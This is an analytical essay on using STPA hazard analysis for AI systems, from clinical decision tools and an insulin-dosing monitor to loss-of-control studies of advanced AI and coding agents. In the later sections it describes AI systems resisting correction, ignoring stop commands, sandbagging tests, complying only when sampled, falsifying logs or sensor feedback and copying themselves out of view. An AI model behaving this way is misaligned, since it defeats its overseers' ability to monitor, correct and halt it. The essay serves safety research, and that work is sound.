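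The accuracy of the score is a separate problem. Jatho and colleagues cite research by Angela Kilby on models that use similar data. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true positives, and these made up 37% of all patients who needed the intervention. In a population of 100,000, the score would flag 1,000 people, of whom 110 would need the intervention and 890 would not. It would miss about 187 others who needed it. Better data might reduce these errors, but even a perfect prediction of diversion would not show whether preventing diversion saves lives.

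The team also used the control loops to find a goal error in the human controllers. The programs rate providers on the combined scores of their patients, which can push a physician to refuse a patient who would benefit from opioids. A physician who does this may understand the patient's needs correctly but put their own rating first. A diagram that showed the score only as a sensor informing the physician about a patient would not have shown this pressure, because the score also helps control the physician, whether or not anyone is formally required to follow it.

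### Recommending a treatment

The goal is easier to see in a model that recommends a treatment than in one that estimates a risk. Researchers at Imperial College London used reinforcement learning to develop the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for patients with sepsis. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards for it in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, the project applied AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that covers a model from its safety requirements through data and training to deployment.

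AMLAS therefore covers the development work that Hagiwara and colleagues leave out. They criticize AMLAS for giving little attention to how clinicians and models interact. They were arguing for STPA, but the two methods seem to complement each other here. A project could use AMLAS to examine how training shaped the model's recommendations and STPA to examine what clinicians do with them.

Sepsis treatment also shows how hard it can be to recognize a proxy. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach, in which clinicians use fluids and, if necessary, drugs to raise blood pressure above a target, usually 65 mmHg. Blood pressure is easy to measure every few minutes, so it would make a convenient reward. But doctors have come to doubt that a single target suits every patient. A model that learned to reach 65 mmHg would learn the accepted practice along with its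 flaws, and a clinician trained in the same practice would have little reason to object.

Some developers reward survival instead. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a model by Raghu and colleagues that chooses among five levels of fluid and five levels of blood-pressure drugs. Its only reward comes at the end of the patient's record and is positive if the patient survived. This reward is much closer to what clinicians want, although it ignores disability among survivors. But it is also sparse, and developers who add rewards for short-term readings to guide training would reintroduce the proxy.

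Past treatment can also serve as the standard when a model is tested. Raghu and colleagues compared the model's recommended doses with those clinicians gave, and found that estimated mortality was lowest where the two matched. This is encouraging, but it could reflect how ill the patients were rather than how good the advice was, because the sickest patients may also be the ones whose treatment departs most from any recommendation.

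### Devices that act without a clinician

An artificial pancreas measures a patient's glucose and delivers insulin automatically. In Rismani and colleagues' operating diagram for their reinforcement-learning version, the learned agent sets the dose and its timing. The patient receives the insulin but cannot send feedback directly to the agent or the pump. The agent receives information about the patient only through the glucose monitor. It is clearly a controller rather than a sensor, because no one has to accept its decision.

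With no clinician to check each dose, engineers can add an automatic check. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, built a monitor that reads the sensor data and the controller's commands and corrects unsafe commands before they reach the pump. They based it on STAMP, the accident model behind STPA. With input from clinicians, analysts list the situations in which each command could lead to a hazard, and then turn each situation into a rule:

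G(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₘ ⟹ ¬u)

Here, φ₁ to φₘ are conditions on the patient's state, u is the command, and G means the rule must hold throughout operation. Whenever all the conditions are true, the controller must not issue the command. A hypothetical rule might forbid extra insulin when glucose is falling by at least β units per minute.

Analysts can write this rule without knowing the right value of β, which differs between patients. The learned part of the monitor is a set of such thresholds. A program fits them to simulated runs in which the team deliberately introduced faults. Suppose glucose was falling by 2, 2.5 and 3 units per minute in three runs that ended in a hazard. The best fit for β is 2, the highest value that covers all three runs. A value of 1 would block many harmless doses, while 2.7 would miss two of the runs. Fitting with ordinary measures of error can produce a threshold that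 is slightly too high, so the team designed a measure that penalizes missed hazards much more heavily.

Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation with two existing controllers and 20 patient profiles. Its average prediction accuracy was up to 1.4 times that of the alternatives, on a score that accounts for both missed hazards and false alarms. Its corrections succeeded in 54% of cases, which is too few for a clinician or engineer to rely on it alone. But like the safety filter on the wingman aircraft, it can stop an unsafe command whatever the cause, including a badly chosen reward. Zhou and colleagues assume that the sensor data are correct or protected by other methods, so the monitor deals with the cases Thomas calls unsafe controller behavior.

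The monitor protects only against the hazards the analysts defined. Zhou and colleagues count a command as unsafe if it leads to a hazardous state within the period that the command can affect. This definition works for a dose that will send glucose dangerously low in the next few hours, but it is less suited to the problem that worried Rismani and colleagues, a reward that favored short-term glucose drops over long-term health. The monitor would allow every dose that kept glucose within the permitted range, even if the pattern of doses harmed the patient over several years.

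A physician reviewing the same doses one at a time might approve them too. Clinicians can correct an adviser when they have other evidence, such as how the patient looks or what happened to similar patients. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* examines such checks in radiotherapy, where users approve the treatment request, the scan and the contours before software completes the plan. A reviewer can spot a contour that misses a visible tumor, but the effects of a doubtful target may not be visible during the review. Someone has to follow patients long enough to find those effects and report the results to the people who choose the target.

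## The AI as the controlled process, with goals its overseers misjudge

When clinicians check a model's advice, they oversee the model, but the controlled process in the STPA diagram is still the patient. An analyst mainly worried about the AI can instead make the AI the controlled process, with people as its controllers and its goals among the things they must estimate.

Barrett and colleagues treat the AI as the controlled process in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). They want to give people worried about losing control of AI a more orderly way to discuss it, and to help those responsible for a particular system find the causes that apply to it.

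### A human controller over a process that contains an AI

Barrett and colleagues sketch several generic control loops, which they call archetypes, and analyze the simplest one in detail. In that loop, a human controller, such as the staff of an AI service provider, sends commands through an actuator to a system that contains an AI, and a sensor returns information about that system. The commands might change the AI's standing instructions, replace or retrain the model, add safeguards to the interface users connect to, or shut the AI down.

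Barrett and colleagues argue that STPA suits this arrangement because it already allows for people inside the controlled process. They say that humans and AI systems are both "grown", depend on large neural networks that outsiders can't easily read, and may deceive. They add that weaker intelligences already control stronger ones, as when a chief executive runs an organization of thousands. They concede that AI may differ from people in its speed, in how hard it optimizes and in how widely it can deceive. The comparison may also overstate the overseers' control, because many copies of one model might share the same goal, whereas a chief executive can rely on employees with different interests to report one another.

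The analysis concentrates on operation and leaves out design and development, regulators and senior management, collusion between AIs, malevolent people, AI that assists the human controller, and automated AI controllers. The last exclusion rules out the driving network, the delivery drone and the insulin agent, because their analysts modeled them as automated controllers.

It may be impossible to control a very advanced AI, and then there would be no effective control structure to draw. Barrett and colleagues reply that the attempt to draw one could still show designers that they should not build the system. They leave open whether their scheme can describe every way of losing control of such an AI.

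### Tables that run in both directions

The main product is a table of loss scenarios for the simple loop. The table describes no particular system, so every row has the same placeholder for a hazard, "System safety constraint X not met". From left to right, the columns run from the hazard back to its causes. Barrett and colleagues recommend this direction to people analyzing a specific system, partly because it keeps the analysis from becoming unmanageable. They also show the columns in reverse order, so that someone concerned about deception, for example, could look up what it might lead to. They expect that version to interest people who work on AI governance.

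One row, which they use to illustrate both directions, concerns goals:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Life-cycle phase | Operation |
| Control action | Continued operation, or the kill switch |
| Loss scenario | The controller does not provide the action, or provides it for the wrong length of time |
| Causal factor | Failure of the controller's process model |
| Description | The AI has different goals from those the designer intended and the controller assumed, and complies only when a command supports its goals or does not interfere with them |
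| Characteristics of the AI | Outer misalignment, agency, situational awareness |

"Agency" here means the AI acts on its own account, and "situational awareness" means it understands its circumstances, such as who oversees it. "Outer misalignment" is a term from AI safety research for a fault in the training objective.

The row combines two events. In one, the overseers misjudge the AI's goals and never use the kill switch, which is an unsafe control action. In the other, they use it and the AI keeps operating. Better information about the AI might lead the overseers to act in the first case, but the second requires a switch that works without the AI's cooperation.

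### What the overseers believe about the goal

Barrett and colleagues describe three scenarios in which the overseers are wrong about what the AI pursues. The scenarios use the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment", which come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Outer alignment means that the objective used in training matches what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means that the trained model pursues that training objective.

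Their example of an inner failure is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, only the agent that seeks doors would do what the programmers wanted. The reward function was sound, but training did not determine which goal the agent learned. The failure would have been an outer one if the programmers had wanted the agent to find the exit but had rewarded it for reaching any door.

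The table sets out the scenarios of Barrett and colleagues in these terms:

| Type | What the overseers believe | What is true | Why tests did not reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer misalignment | Developers optimized the AI for X | The reward function specified X′, because X is hard to specify | The tests don't distinguish X from X′ |
| Inner misalignment | The AI pursues X | Training produced an AI that pursues Y | The AI's behavior in the test conditions looks right |
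| Deceptive alignment | Tests have verified that the AI is aligned | The AI behaves well in tests as a strategy, and pursues its own objective when it is unlikely to be caught | The AI recognizes that it is in a test |

In the first two cases, better tests could correct the overseers' belief. A maze with blue doors would be enough for the navigating agent. In the third case, more tests of the same kind would make the overseers more confident in a false belief. They would need tests that the AI can't distinguish from real use, or a way to examine its internals.

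Barrett and colleagues attribute the inner failure to a "mesa-optimizer", a term Hubinger and colleagues coined for a trained model that searches among options and scores them against an objective represented inside it. A model's behavior does not establish whether it has this internal structure, and Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions that produce such models are very poorly understood. An STPA doesn't need to assume that a model works this way, because overseers who expect the agent to go to doors are mistaken if it goes to red objects, whether it plans its route or follows a habit. The "goal" in a goal error is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues call the "behavioral objective", a weaker term for whatever a system's behavior appears to optimize.

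Drawing the AI as the controlled process should lead an analyst to ask what feedback would reveal its goal, but the analysis is limited to operation, which excludes much of that feedback. Barrett and colleagues consider interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, and tests for deception better suited to development than to operation. During operation, they expect the sensors to report on the surrounding system or the AI's behavior. The overseers therefore have to infer the goal from the kind of evidence that failed to reveal it in all three scenarios.

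A wrong belief about an AI's goal is more serious when the AI acts much faster than people can respond. Its overseers can't wait for feedback and then correct it, so they have to predict what it will do, and their prediction depends on what they think it is trying to achieve.

The overseers can also misjudge the AI's capability. They may have set up safeguards for a weaker system because the AI deliberately underperformed in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. An analyst who records only that the overseers underestimated the AI would miss the more worrying fact that the AI had some reason to hide its ability.

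### When the process does not comply

Goals enter the analysis again in scenarios where the overseers issue a command and the AI doesn't carry it out. Barrett and colleagues give four reasons:

- The AI pursues the intended objectives but understands the situation better than the overseers, and it refuses a command that would cause a hazard.
- The AI optimizes only some of the intended goals and ignores commands that serve the others.
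- The AI has all the intended goals but ranks them differently.
- The AI has separate goals and complies only when a command doesn't get in their way.

Only the last three are goal errors. In the first, the overseers have the false belief, and forcing the AI to obey would make things worse. Analysts who treated every refusal as a sign of a bad goal would therefore sometimes recommend the wrong remedy.

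In Thomas's classes, a refusal is unsafe process behavior (Class 4). For a valve or a wheel brake, such a scenario usually involves a fault or a disturbance. An AI can fail to respond because of its goals, and it can also affect the other parts of the control loop. In one scenario, the AI manipulates the system that authenticates commands and treats its real overseers as impostors. In others, it supplies false information to the sensor, so the feedback that engineers normally treat as a measurement of the process may show whatever the AI chooses.

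*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that takes its title from Leveson's book on STAMP, extends this point to higher levels of control. It places an AI agent below the teams that develop and deploy it, with company leadership above them and society, including regulators and courts, at the top. A capable agent could "act back" on any of these levels. It could falsify the logs that a deployer relies on, copy itself to a place where the deployer has no logs, or influence regulators through lobbying. The essay therefore treats loss of control as a series of breaches that can make one another worse. An analyst using the smaller loop could identify the falsified logs but could not represent the lobbying, because that diagram does not include regulators.

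Barrett and colleagues also describe what amounts to a goal error in the human controller, although they don't use that term. People may recognize that they need to take an AI offline and still refuse, because their company depends on it for revenue or they have staked their reputations on it. This scenario appears under an inadequate control algorithm, where STPA would ordinarily put it. The AI's own goals appear under the overseers' process model or the behavior of the process, because an AI drawn as the process has no control algorithm in the diagram. The same kind of error is therefore classified differently depending on whether a human or the AI makes it.

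### A chat-monitoring agent at an intelligence agency

Barrett and colleagues apply the tables to an invented system to show that they can help with a specific case. In the example, a national intelligence agency has legal access to the chat groups of people it suspects of planning terrorism. An AI agent reads the conversations, with help from news feeds and other intelligence, and flags any bomb threat to a human intelligence officer. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bomb threat.

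The human operators who oversee the agent are the controller. They can retrain it or change its instructions, add or remove terms that should lead to a flag, and require extra screening before anyone acts on a flag. They get feedback by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations and by comparing the agent's flags with threats they learn about from other sources. Unsafe control actions include failing to take an inadequate agent out of service, or doing so too late.

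The general reasons for not complying became more specific in this case:

| General reason | What the monitoring agent does | What kind of error it is |
|---|---|---|
| It optimizes only some goals | It flags listed terms but omits the reasoning that officers need to act in time | Goal error |
| It complies for reasons of its own | It flags correctly because this suits its goals, then responds unpredictably to an update and misses more threats | Unclear, because the scenario doesn't specify the goals |
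| It knows better than the overseers | It uses patterns that predict threats better than the listed terms, or leaves out a term that would swamp reviewers with false alarms | Belief error by the operators |
| It ranks goals differently | It puts privacy first and does not flag threats when a flag would identify the people involved | Goal error |
| It has separate goals | It wants to learn as much as it can, absorbs misinformation that a certain group is harmless, and hides its failure to flag that group | Mainly a belief error by the agent |

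The last row is supposed to show an AI with its own agenda, but the agent misses the threat because of a false belief about the group. Its wish to learn explains how it came across the misinformation. Neither the belief nor the wish explains why the agent would hide what it was doing, so an analyst would have to add another goal, such as avoiding correction, to complete the scenario.

None of these scenarios is a clear case of inner misalignment, in which the training objective is sound but the agent learns a different one. The scenario with a separate goal comes closest, but Barrett and colleagues don't trace that goal to training. The scenarios do include deception, and they describe it much more concretely than the general row does. The agent knows how the operators choose their samples, so it complies only when it expects them to look. It may also alter the record of a conversation so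 that its decision appears correct. These details suggest precautions that the general row does not, such as sampling in a way the agent can't predict and keeping the original conversations where it can't change them.

Even without deception, sampling would be weak feedback. If one in 100,000 unflagged conversations contains a missed threat, operators who read 1,000 unflagged conversations at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing one. The comparison with other sources matters more because it starts from threats that somebody else has found.

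The privacy scenario is the most useful of the set because it has a definite cause, the developers' training the agent to value privacy highly, and effects that the operators could easily misread. If they thought the agent was missing coded language, they would add more terms to the list, which would not help. As with the driving network, a paired test could help. The operators could give the agent two versions of the same invented plot, where raising a flag would expose the speakers' identities in only the first. If the agent flagged only the second, that would point to a goal error.

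The list of losses determines whether the agent's concern for privacy is an error. The case formally lists only the explosion, so any weight the agent gives to privacy counts as an error. Many people would add the exposure of innocent people's conversations to the list. Flagging and not flagging could then both be hazardous, as braking and not braking were for the driving network when another car was close behind. Somebody would have to decide how much intrusion the agency should accept and compare the agent's behavior with that decision.

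The case also shows how operators can increase the danger by correcting the agent, which the general scenarios only hint at. When the agent rightly departs from the list of terms, the operators notice through sampling, mistakenly assume that it is malfunctioning and force it to comply. A control loop is well suited to exposing this sort of interaction.

### Finding hazards and filing them

Barrett and colleagues name goal errors more openly than the vehicle studies do. The drone analysts had to trace a close pass back to the reward, whereas Barrett and colleagues' tables include the possibility that an AI has goals its designers didn't intend. Their framework describes how misaligned goals can lead to a loss of control, but they say it does not attempt to address alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals that people intend.

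These goals probably did not come from STPA. Hubinger and colleagues had already described the progression from outer misalignment to inner misalignment to deception in 2019. Barrett and colleagues filled in their table by taking each part of the loop in turn and asking how an advanced AI inside the process could cause a loss of control through it. Someone who had never heard of deceptive alignment might have reached it by asking how feedback could mislead the overseers, but people who already knew the literature were bound to include it. Barrett and colleagues themselves write that they are not applying STPA when they build the general scheme, because they are not looking for hazards in any particular system.

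They defend the tables as prompts. An analyst would do an ordinary STPA of a real system and, on reaching the loss scenarios, use the rows as "guidewords" for causes that might otherwise be missed. They cite Thomas's formal scenarios as a precedent for starting with abstract descriptions and adding detail later. Thomas also accepts that the analyst may not know why feedback would be inadequate, and says the framework is meant to help the analyst ask subject experts the right questions. On this view, it doesn't matter that the knowledge came from AI safety researchers, as long as it reaches an engineer who lacks it.

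That is a good argument for using the tables as a checklist, though calling them a useful checklist is a smaller claim than saying they lead to discoveries. The rows about goals are very general. "The AI has a different set of goals" applies to any system with an advanced AI in it and doesn't indicate what the goals might be. Barrett and colleagues had to supply the concern for privacy themselves. An engineer who relied on the table could copy the general row into a report and believe the analysis had covered goals.

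The evidence that the prompts work is thin so far. Barrett and colleagues report that the framework was easy to apply and that many of its rows fit the monitoring agent, but they wrote the rows and invented the agent themselves. They also cite *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* for the claim that the method finds causes less structured analysis may miss. That study counts language-model agents among the controllers, so its results don't show that analysts who place the AI in the controlled process would find the same causes. A fairer trial would give two groups of engineers the same real system, let only one group use the tables, and count the specific goals each group identified.

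Engineers would also need to trace a suspected goal to its source. In the monitoring case, the decision to reward privacy came during development, which is outside the diagram. The operators can retrain the agent once they suspect a problem, but the analysis doesn't cover why the developers chose that emphasis or whether anyone told them what the agent would be used for. Barrett and colleagues list the other life-cycle phases and the interactions between them as future work.

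## AI agents as controllers whose intent is assumed from outside

Barrett and colleagues asked what an AI's overseers believe about its goals. Other analysts avoid that question. They model the AI agent as a controller and examine its control actions, but they assume from the start that it may be hostile or indifferent to the harm it does, without trying to explain why it would be.

Analysts can bring this assumption into an STPA in two ways. Some take it from a threat model, which describes who or what might attack the system and what they would want. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, for example, Simon Mylius took the agent's possible hostility from an earlier threat model, and the faults he found were in the people, organization and software around the agent. Other analysts rely on the worst-case clause in STPA's definition of a hazard. If a dangerous state would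 lead to a loss only when the agent acted harmfully, they assume the agent does so.

Either way, the analysis can explain how a harmful action got past the safeguards without explaining why the agent took it.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Aurelio Carlucci of the University of Oxford and three colleagues rely mainly on the worst-case clause. They analyze a coding agent that a generic frontier AI company uses to write its own software. They based their description of the company on published safety frameworks, risk reports, regulation and research, and they don't claim that any real company works exactly this way.

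The researchers assume the company has a fairly full set of safeguards, including monitoring of the agent's activity, human review of its code and limits on what it can run, and ask whether a serious risk of losing control remains. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, a company could lose control of an agent even if the agent had no intention of escaping it.

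The control structure has three controllers. A safety and security oversight team can shut down a running copy of the agent or replace its output with a response from a more trusted model. A software engineer can also shut the agent down, give it instructions by chat and change its permissions. The agent writes code and runs shell commands. The company's codebase is the main controlled process, although the engineer and the agent are controlled processes too.

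Carlucci and colleagues list six losses but concentrate on the loss of intellectual property or proprietary information (L-1) and the loss of human agency or control over internal infrastructure or the codebase (L-6). The table gives their eight hazards in shortened form. The last column, which is not theirs, lists what else would have to happen for a hazard to lead to a loss.

| Hazard | What would turn it into a loss |
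|---|---|
| H-1: The agent has more permissions than its task requires | It uses the extra permissions harmfully |
| H-2: AI output enters the system without effective independent verification | Some of the output is harmful |
| H-3: Only automated components filter critical feedback before it reaches a human | The filters remove a sign of harm |
| H-4: Safeguards don't match the model's capabilities or autonomy | The agent does something they can't stop |
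| H-5: The agent has a task beyond its validated range | It acts unsafely on that task |
| H-6: The agent works faster than overseers can detect problems and intervene | Some of its actions are harmful |
| H-7: The system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria, monitoring tools or training data | The evaluation misses a fault |
| H-8: Dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | Somebody needs to undo or stop the agent's work |

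None of the eight hazards mentions the agent's goals, which is correct because STPA keeps causes out of hazards. But the agent's goals could still matter in most rows of the last column. Unverified code does damage only if something is wrong with it, and the analysts can assume under the worst-case clause that something is, without deciding whether the cause would be a mistake, an intruder or the agent's own goals.

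However, the clause refers to environmental conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues draw the system boundary around the whole company, so the agent is inside it. The company trains the agent and so helps determine its intent. An analysis that treats this intent like the wind, which a chemical plant's operators can't control, places it outside the system despite the company's influence over it.

### The agent's unsafe actions

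Of the 22 unsafe control actions in the study, the engineer and the oversight team account for 16, including shutting the agent down too late and leaving it with permissions it doesn't need. The agent accounts for the other six.

Carlucci and colleagues used Thomas's four classes of scenario to explain them all. A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, and the team verified them. Because these were too detailed for such a simple control structure, a second copy of the model grouped them into 35 general scenarios. The table shows which general scenarios the team linked to each of the agent's actions.

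| Unsafe control action by the agent | General scenarios linked to it | Does any cite an aim? |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-6.1: Writes no code after a valid instruction | Incomplete idea of what counts as harm; lack of expertise; feedback that measures the wrong thing; outdated feedback; output that is unsafe only in combination with existing code | No |
| UCA-6.2: Writes code with vulnerabilities, backdoors or other harmful content | Too much trust, based on past performance | No |
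| UCA-6.3a: Writes code before the task description is complete | Eagerness to start or finish; delayed feedback; ambiguous feedback; automated systems have already used the output | Yes |
| UCA-6.3b: Writes code after someone has canceled the task or told it to stop | Too much trust; misread scope; eagerness to start or finish | Yes |
| UCA-7.1: Runs commands beyond the scope of its task | Misread scope; information from the wrong context | No |
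| UCA-7.2: Does not run commands that the task requires | The agent works around a restriction | No |

The eagerness scenario is the only one of the 35 that specifies what a learned controller pursues. Training has led the controller to put finishing a task, or starting it quickly, ahead of obeying a stop signal or waiting for full instructions. This is a goal error, because the agent may know that the engineer has told it to stop and still carry on. A few other scenarios describe an agent that resists or works around a command, but they don't give a reason.

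The most serious item in the table, harmful code, has the weakest explanation. In its only scenario, a controller becomes so confident in the process it controls that it stops checking the output. This more naturally means that people trust the agent too much, which would explain how harmful code gets through review but not why the agent wrote it. Read literally, it means that the agent trusts the codebase too much, which hardly explains a backdoor.

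The entry for harmful code also combines different kinds of error. An agent might write a vulnerability because it doesn't know that a function is unsafe, or because training rewarded code for passing tests regardless of security. A deliberate backdoor would need a different explanation. It may be reasonable to treat all three together when designing the review process, but improving the agent would require knowing which had occurred.

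Carlucci and colleagues say more about human motives. In one scenario, a controller knows the safe action but avoids it because of its negative organizational or personal consequences. They apply this scenario only to the engineer and the oversight team, for example when someone should shut the agent down and doesn't. It would also make sense to ask what an agent trained on rewards stands to gain from the unsafe choice.

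The table supports only tentative conclusions. The published list contains only the general scenarios, and some of the original 250 may have included more detail about the agent's aims. The grouping is also loose in places. For example, a vulnerability that arises when new code combines with old code can't explain why the agent wrote nothing, and would make much more sense as a cause of harmful code. The team warn that using a language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they call the listed scenarios candidates.

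### Why the study looks at the deployment

Carlucci and colleagues deliberately don't analyze the model's internals. They argue that most existing frameworks focus on loss of control caused by misalignment in the model, such as deception, and give little coverage to the organization around it. Tests of a model can't show that nobody is responsible for updating its permissions, or that an urgent warning is waiting in a queue. The team present their work as a complement to model-focused assurance and don't claim that the agent's goals are unimportant.

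They also have a practical reason to leave the agent's intent as an assumption in the STPA. They considered estimating the probability of each step toward a loss of control, but judged tests of what models tend to do too immature to supply reliable figures. If nobody can measure an agent's intentions well, an analyst who wrote them into the control algorithm might give readers false confidence.

In the study's featured example, the oversight team shuts the agent down only after it has produced harmful output. This could happen because the overseers recognize the danger but have to wait for the organization's decision process, or because the warning reaches them late. A company could correct either problem without knowing the agent's motives, and testing the model alone would reveal neither.

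Carlucci and colleagues report that they could apply STPA's default method with little adaptation, whereas Senczyszyn, whose team tested the delivery drone, had declared STPA insufficient for reinforcement learning. The difference probably comes largely from what each team examined. The drone team examined a trained policy, while Carlucci and colleagues mostly examined people giving recognizable commands, such as "shut down" or "change permissions", which STPA already handled well. STPA's easy transfer to AI deployments is therefore weak evidence that it can explain what a trained agent does.

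### Agents that use tools

Several other studies from 2026 apply STPA to language-model agents that can call tools, such as a calendar or an email program. They also treat intent as coming from outside the agent, but mostly from human attackers.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, consider an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the other person, revealing the reason. No attacker is involved. The team say such an agent could do harm through "natural model mistakes or deliberate attacks", and they design the same protection for both.

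Their version of STPA starts with the people affected and what they value, and defines losses in terms of those values. The analyst then identifies the behavior that could cause each loss and writes a requirement to prevent it. The steps they describe include neither a control structure nor loss scenarios, so nothing in them would lead an analyst to ask why the agent revealed the appointment. The agent may not have recognized the information as private (a belief error), or training may have taught it to give full explanations even when that compromises privacy (a goal error).

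The distinction doesn't matter for the protection itself. The team turns each requirement into a rule that a program outside the agent can check whenever the agent tries to use a tool. One rule stops the agent from sending an event's private details to someone who isn't attending. Another requires it to email every attendee after changing an event. When a rule isn't enough to decide, the program prompts the user.

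The team tested the idea in Alloy, a language for writing formal models that a program can check. Without the rules, the checker quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. After the team added the rules, it found no leaks in sequences up to the length it searched, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This shows that the rules are consistent and prevent leaks in the model within that search limit. A real calendar would also need accurate labels for private information, and the team had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules.

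*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) says that whether a requirement is labeled safety or security depends on the source of risk somebody has in mind, not on how the rule is written. Safety requirements usually concern accidents and security requirements concern adversaries, but a rule such as "refunds above $50 require approval" can serve both purposes. An agent might break it by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it.

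The researchers used STPA to help write rules for an AI agent that works with medical records. An automated tool produced 5,138 candidate requirements, far more than anyone could review. The team sampled and merged these down to 38, then added 50 that a language model had written directly from a description of the agent. The aim was to obtain a plausible set of rules rather than a full hazard analysis, and no safety expert judged the results.

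*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that helps people do STPA. The controllers are the language model, three automated parts of the tool and an on-call engineer. The hazards the paper highlights include a call to the model that nobody logs and a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors. Hostile intent comes from outside, when someone tampers with the system description to steer the analysis. An analyst could also examine the model's own tendencies. A model trained to write short, tidy summaries might drop an unusual scenario even without tampering, which would matter in a study that used such a model to reduce 250 scenarios to 35.

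In STPA-Sec, the security version of the method, analysts don't consider the attacker until late in the analysis. In workshop slides on applying it to AI, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, or SEI (2026), describes it as thinking like the defender, who starts with the losses to prevent. Red teaming starts instead with people attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to SEI, red teams that test generative AI tend to attack the model alone and fail to connect what they find to real-world harm. Starting from losses corrects for that, but it doesn't explain why an agent would cause harm when no attacker is present.

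### Safeguards that work whatever the agent wants

The main argument for assuming intent is that blocking an unsafe action works whatever the reason for the action, so a safeguard's designers don't have to settle whether a language model has goals. The same argument favored the wingman aircraft's safety filter. An analyst who attributed a particular goal to the agent might build safeguards against that goal and neglect others.

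Hong, She and colleagues provide some evidence that such safeguards are practical. They examined rules for three agents: the medical-records assistant, a customer-service agent and a voice assistant for cars. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements that applied to the agents (74%). Most needed only a simple check. An airline's booking system, for instance, can refuse to cancel a flight that has already flown. When the team left such rules to the agent's judgment, the agent broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing them in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

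In the customer-service tests, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 also cut the share of runs that broke a requirement from 52% to 20%. The team argues that 20% is still too high for a company that can't tolerate a single leaked patient database. But the drop shows how much the violation rate depends on the model, and analysts who take the agent's behavior as given will not look for such improvements.

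Code could not enforce the remaining 26% of the requirements, which include not inventing information, keeping a neutral tone and deciding whether a customer has really asked for compensation. The share that code could enforce was lowest for the medical-records assistant, at 34 of 57, compared with 59 of 69 for the other two agents together. For the requirements that code could not enforce, Hong, She and colleagues suggest using another language model as a judge, and accept that some risk will remain. The company then depends on what training has taught the agent or the judge to favor.

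The effectiveness of human review also depends on the agent's intent. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of accidental flaws in an agent's code. Their catch rate for deliberate flaws could be very different, because an agent that meant harm would not choose its flaws at random. A fixed rule that denies access to a database works equally well whether or not the agent means harm, but a safeguard that relies on noticing a problem may not.

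This limitation is explicit in another part of the coding-agent study, which uses the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). FRAM examines how ordinary variation in people's and machines' work can combine to cause harm even when nothing has failed. Carlucci and colleagues warn that it assumes everyone and everything is doing its best under imperfect conditions, and not deliberately optimizing against the controls. None of the four patterns they found requires a strategic agent. Unlike the FRAM analysis, the STPA analysis allows for a hostile agent, which matters to anyone combining the two.

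The worst-case assumption may also be hard to maintain, judging by one of the FRAM patterns. Over months, a company grants more exceptions to its permissions and removes monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. Reviewers have more code changes to check but no more time. Each adjustment seems reasonable, particularly if the agent has behaved well, but together they weaken several safeguards. Even if the analysts assume a hostile agent, people who work with a helpful one every day may stop making that assumption.

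### Nothing points back to training

For an AI company, the larger drawback of assuming intent is that the analysis gives the company no reason to change the agent. Carlucci and colleagues turn each hazard into three constraints, to prevent it, to detect and correct it, and to recover after a loss. None of the 24 constraints requires anyone to examine the agent's reward or retrain the agent. The closest one requires training data to be independent of the system under evaluation, which concerns who influenced the data rather than what the agent learned to pursue from it.

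The recovery constraint for inadequate safeguards requires the company, after a loss, to halt the agent, audit what it did, repair the damage and check that the safeguards now match its capabilities. The agent may then resume work. If it caused the loss because it prioritized finishing a task over obeying a stop command, it will return with the same priorities.

Carlucci and colleagues' description of a typical company lists updating the training process as a possible response to an incident, but in their STPA diagram the oversight team can only shut the agent down or replace its output. If they had added retraining as a control action, they would also have had to consider unsafe versions of it, such as retraining too late or with the wrong reward. By contrast, Barrett and colleagues suggest that their monitoring agent withholds warnings because training taught it to value privacy highly,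 which is something developers could change.

Stronger safeguards can compensate for a bad goal only up to a point. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful changes a month and reviewers stop 95 of them. If the company uses the agent ten times as much, 50 harmful changes will get through each month, up from 5, even if reviewers still stop 95% of them. Retraining that prevented nine out of ten harmful changes would bring the number back to 5 without better review.

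How much it matters to treat an agent's intent as an outside condition depends on who is doing the analysis. A business that builds a calendar agent on someone else's model can't retrain that model, so it loses little by making this assumption. The company in the coding-agent study can retrain its model, so the same assumption leaves something it could change out of the analysis.

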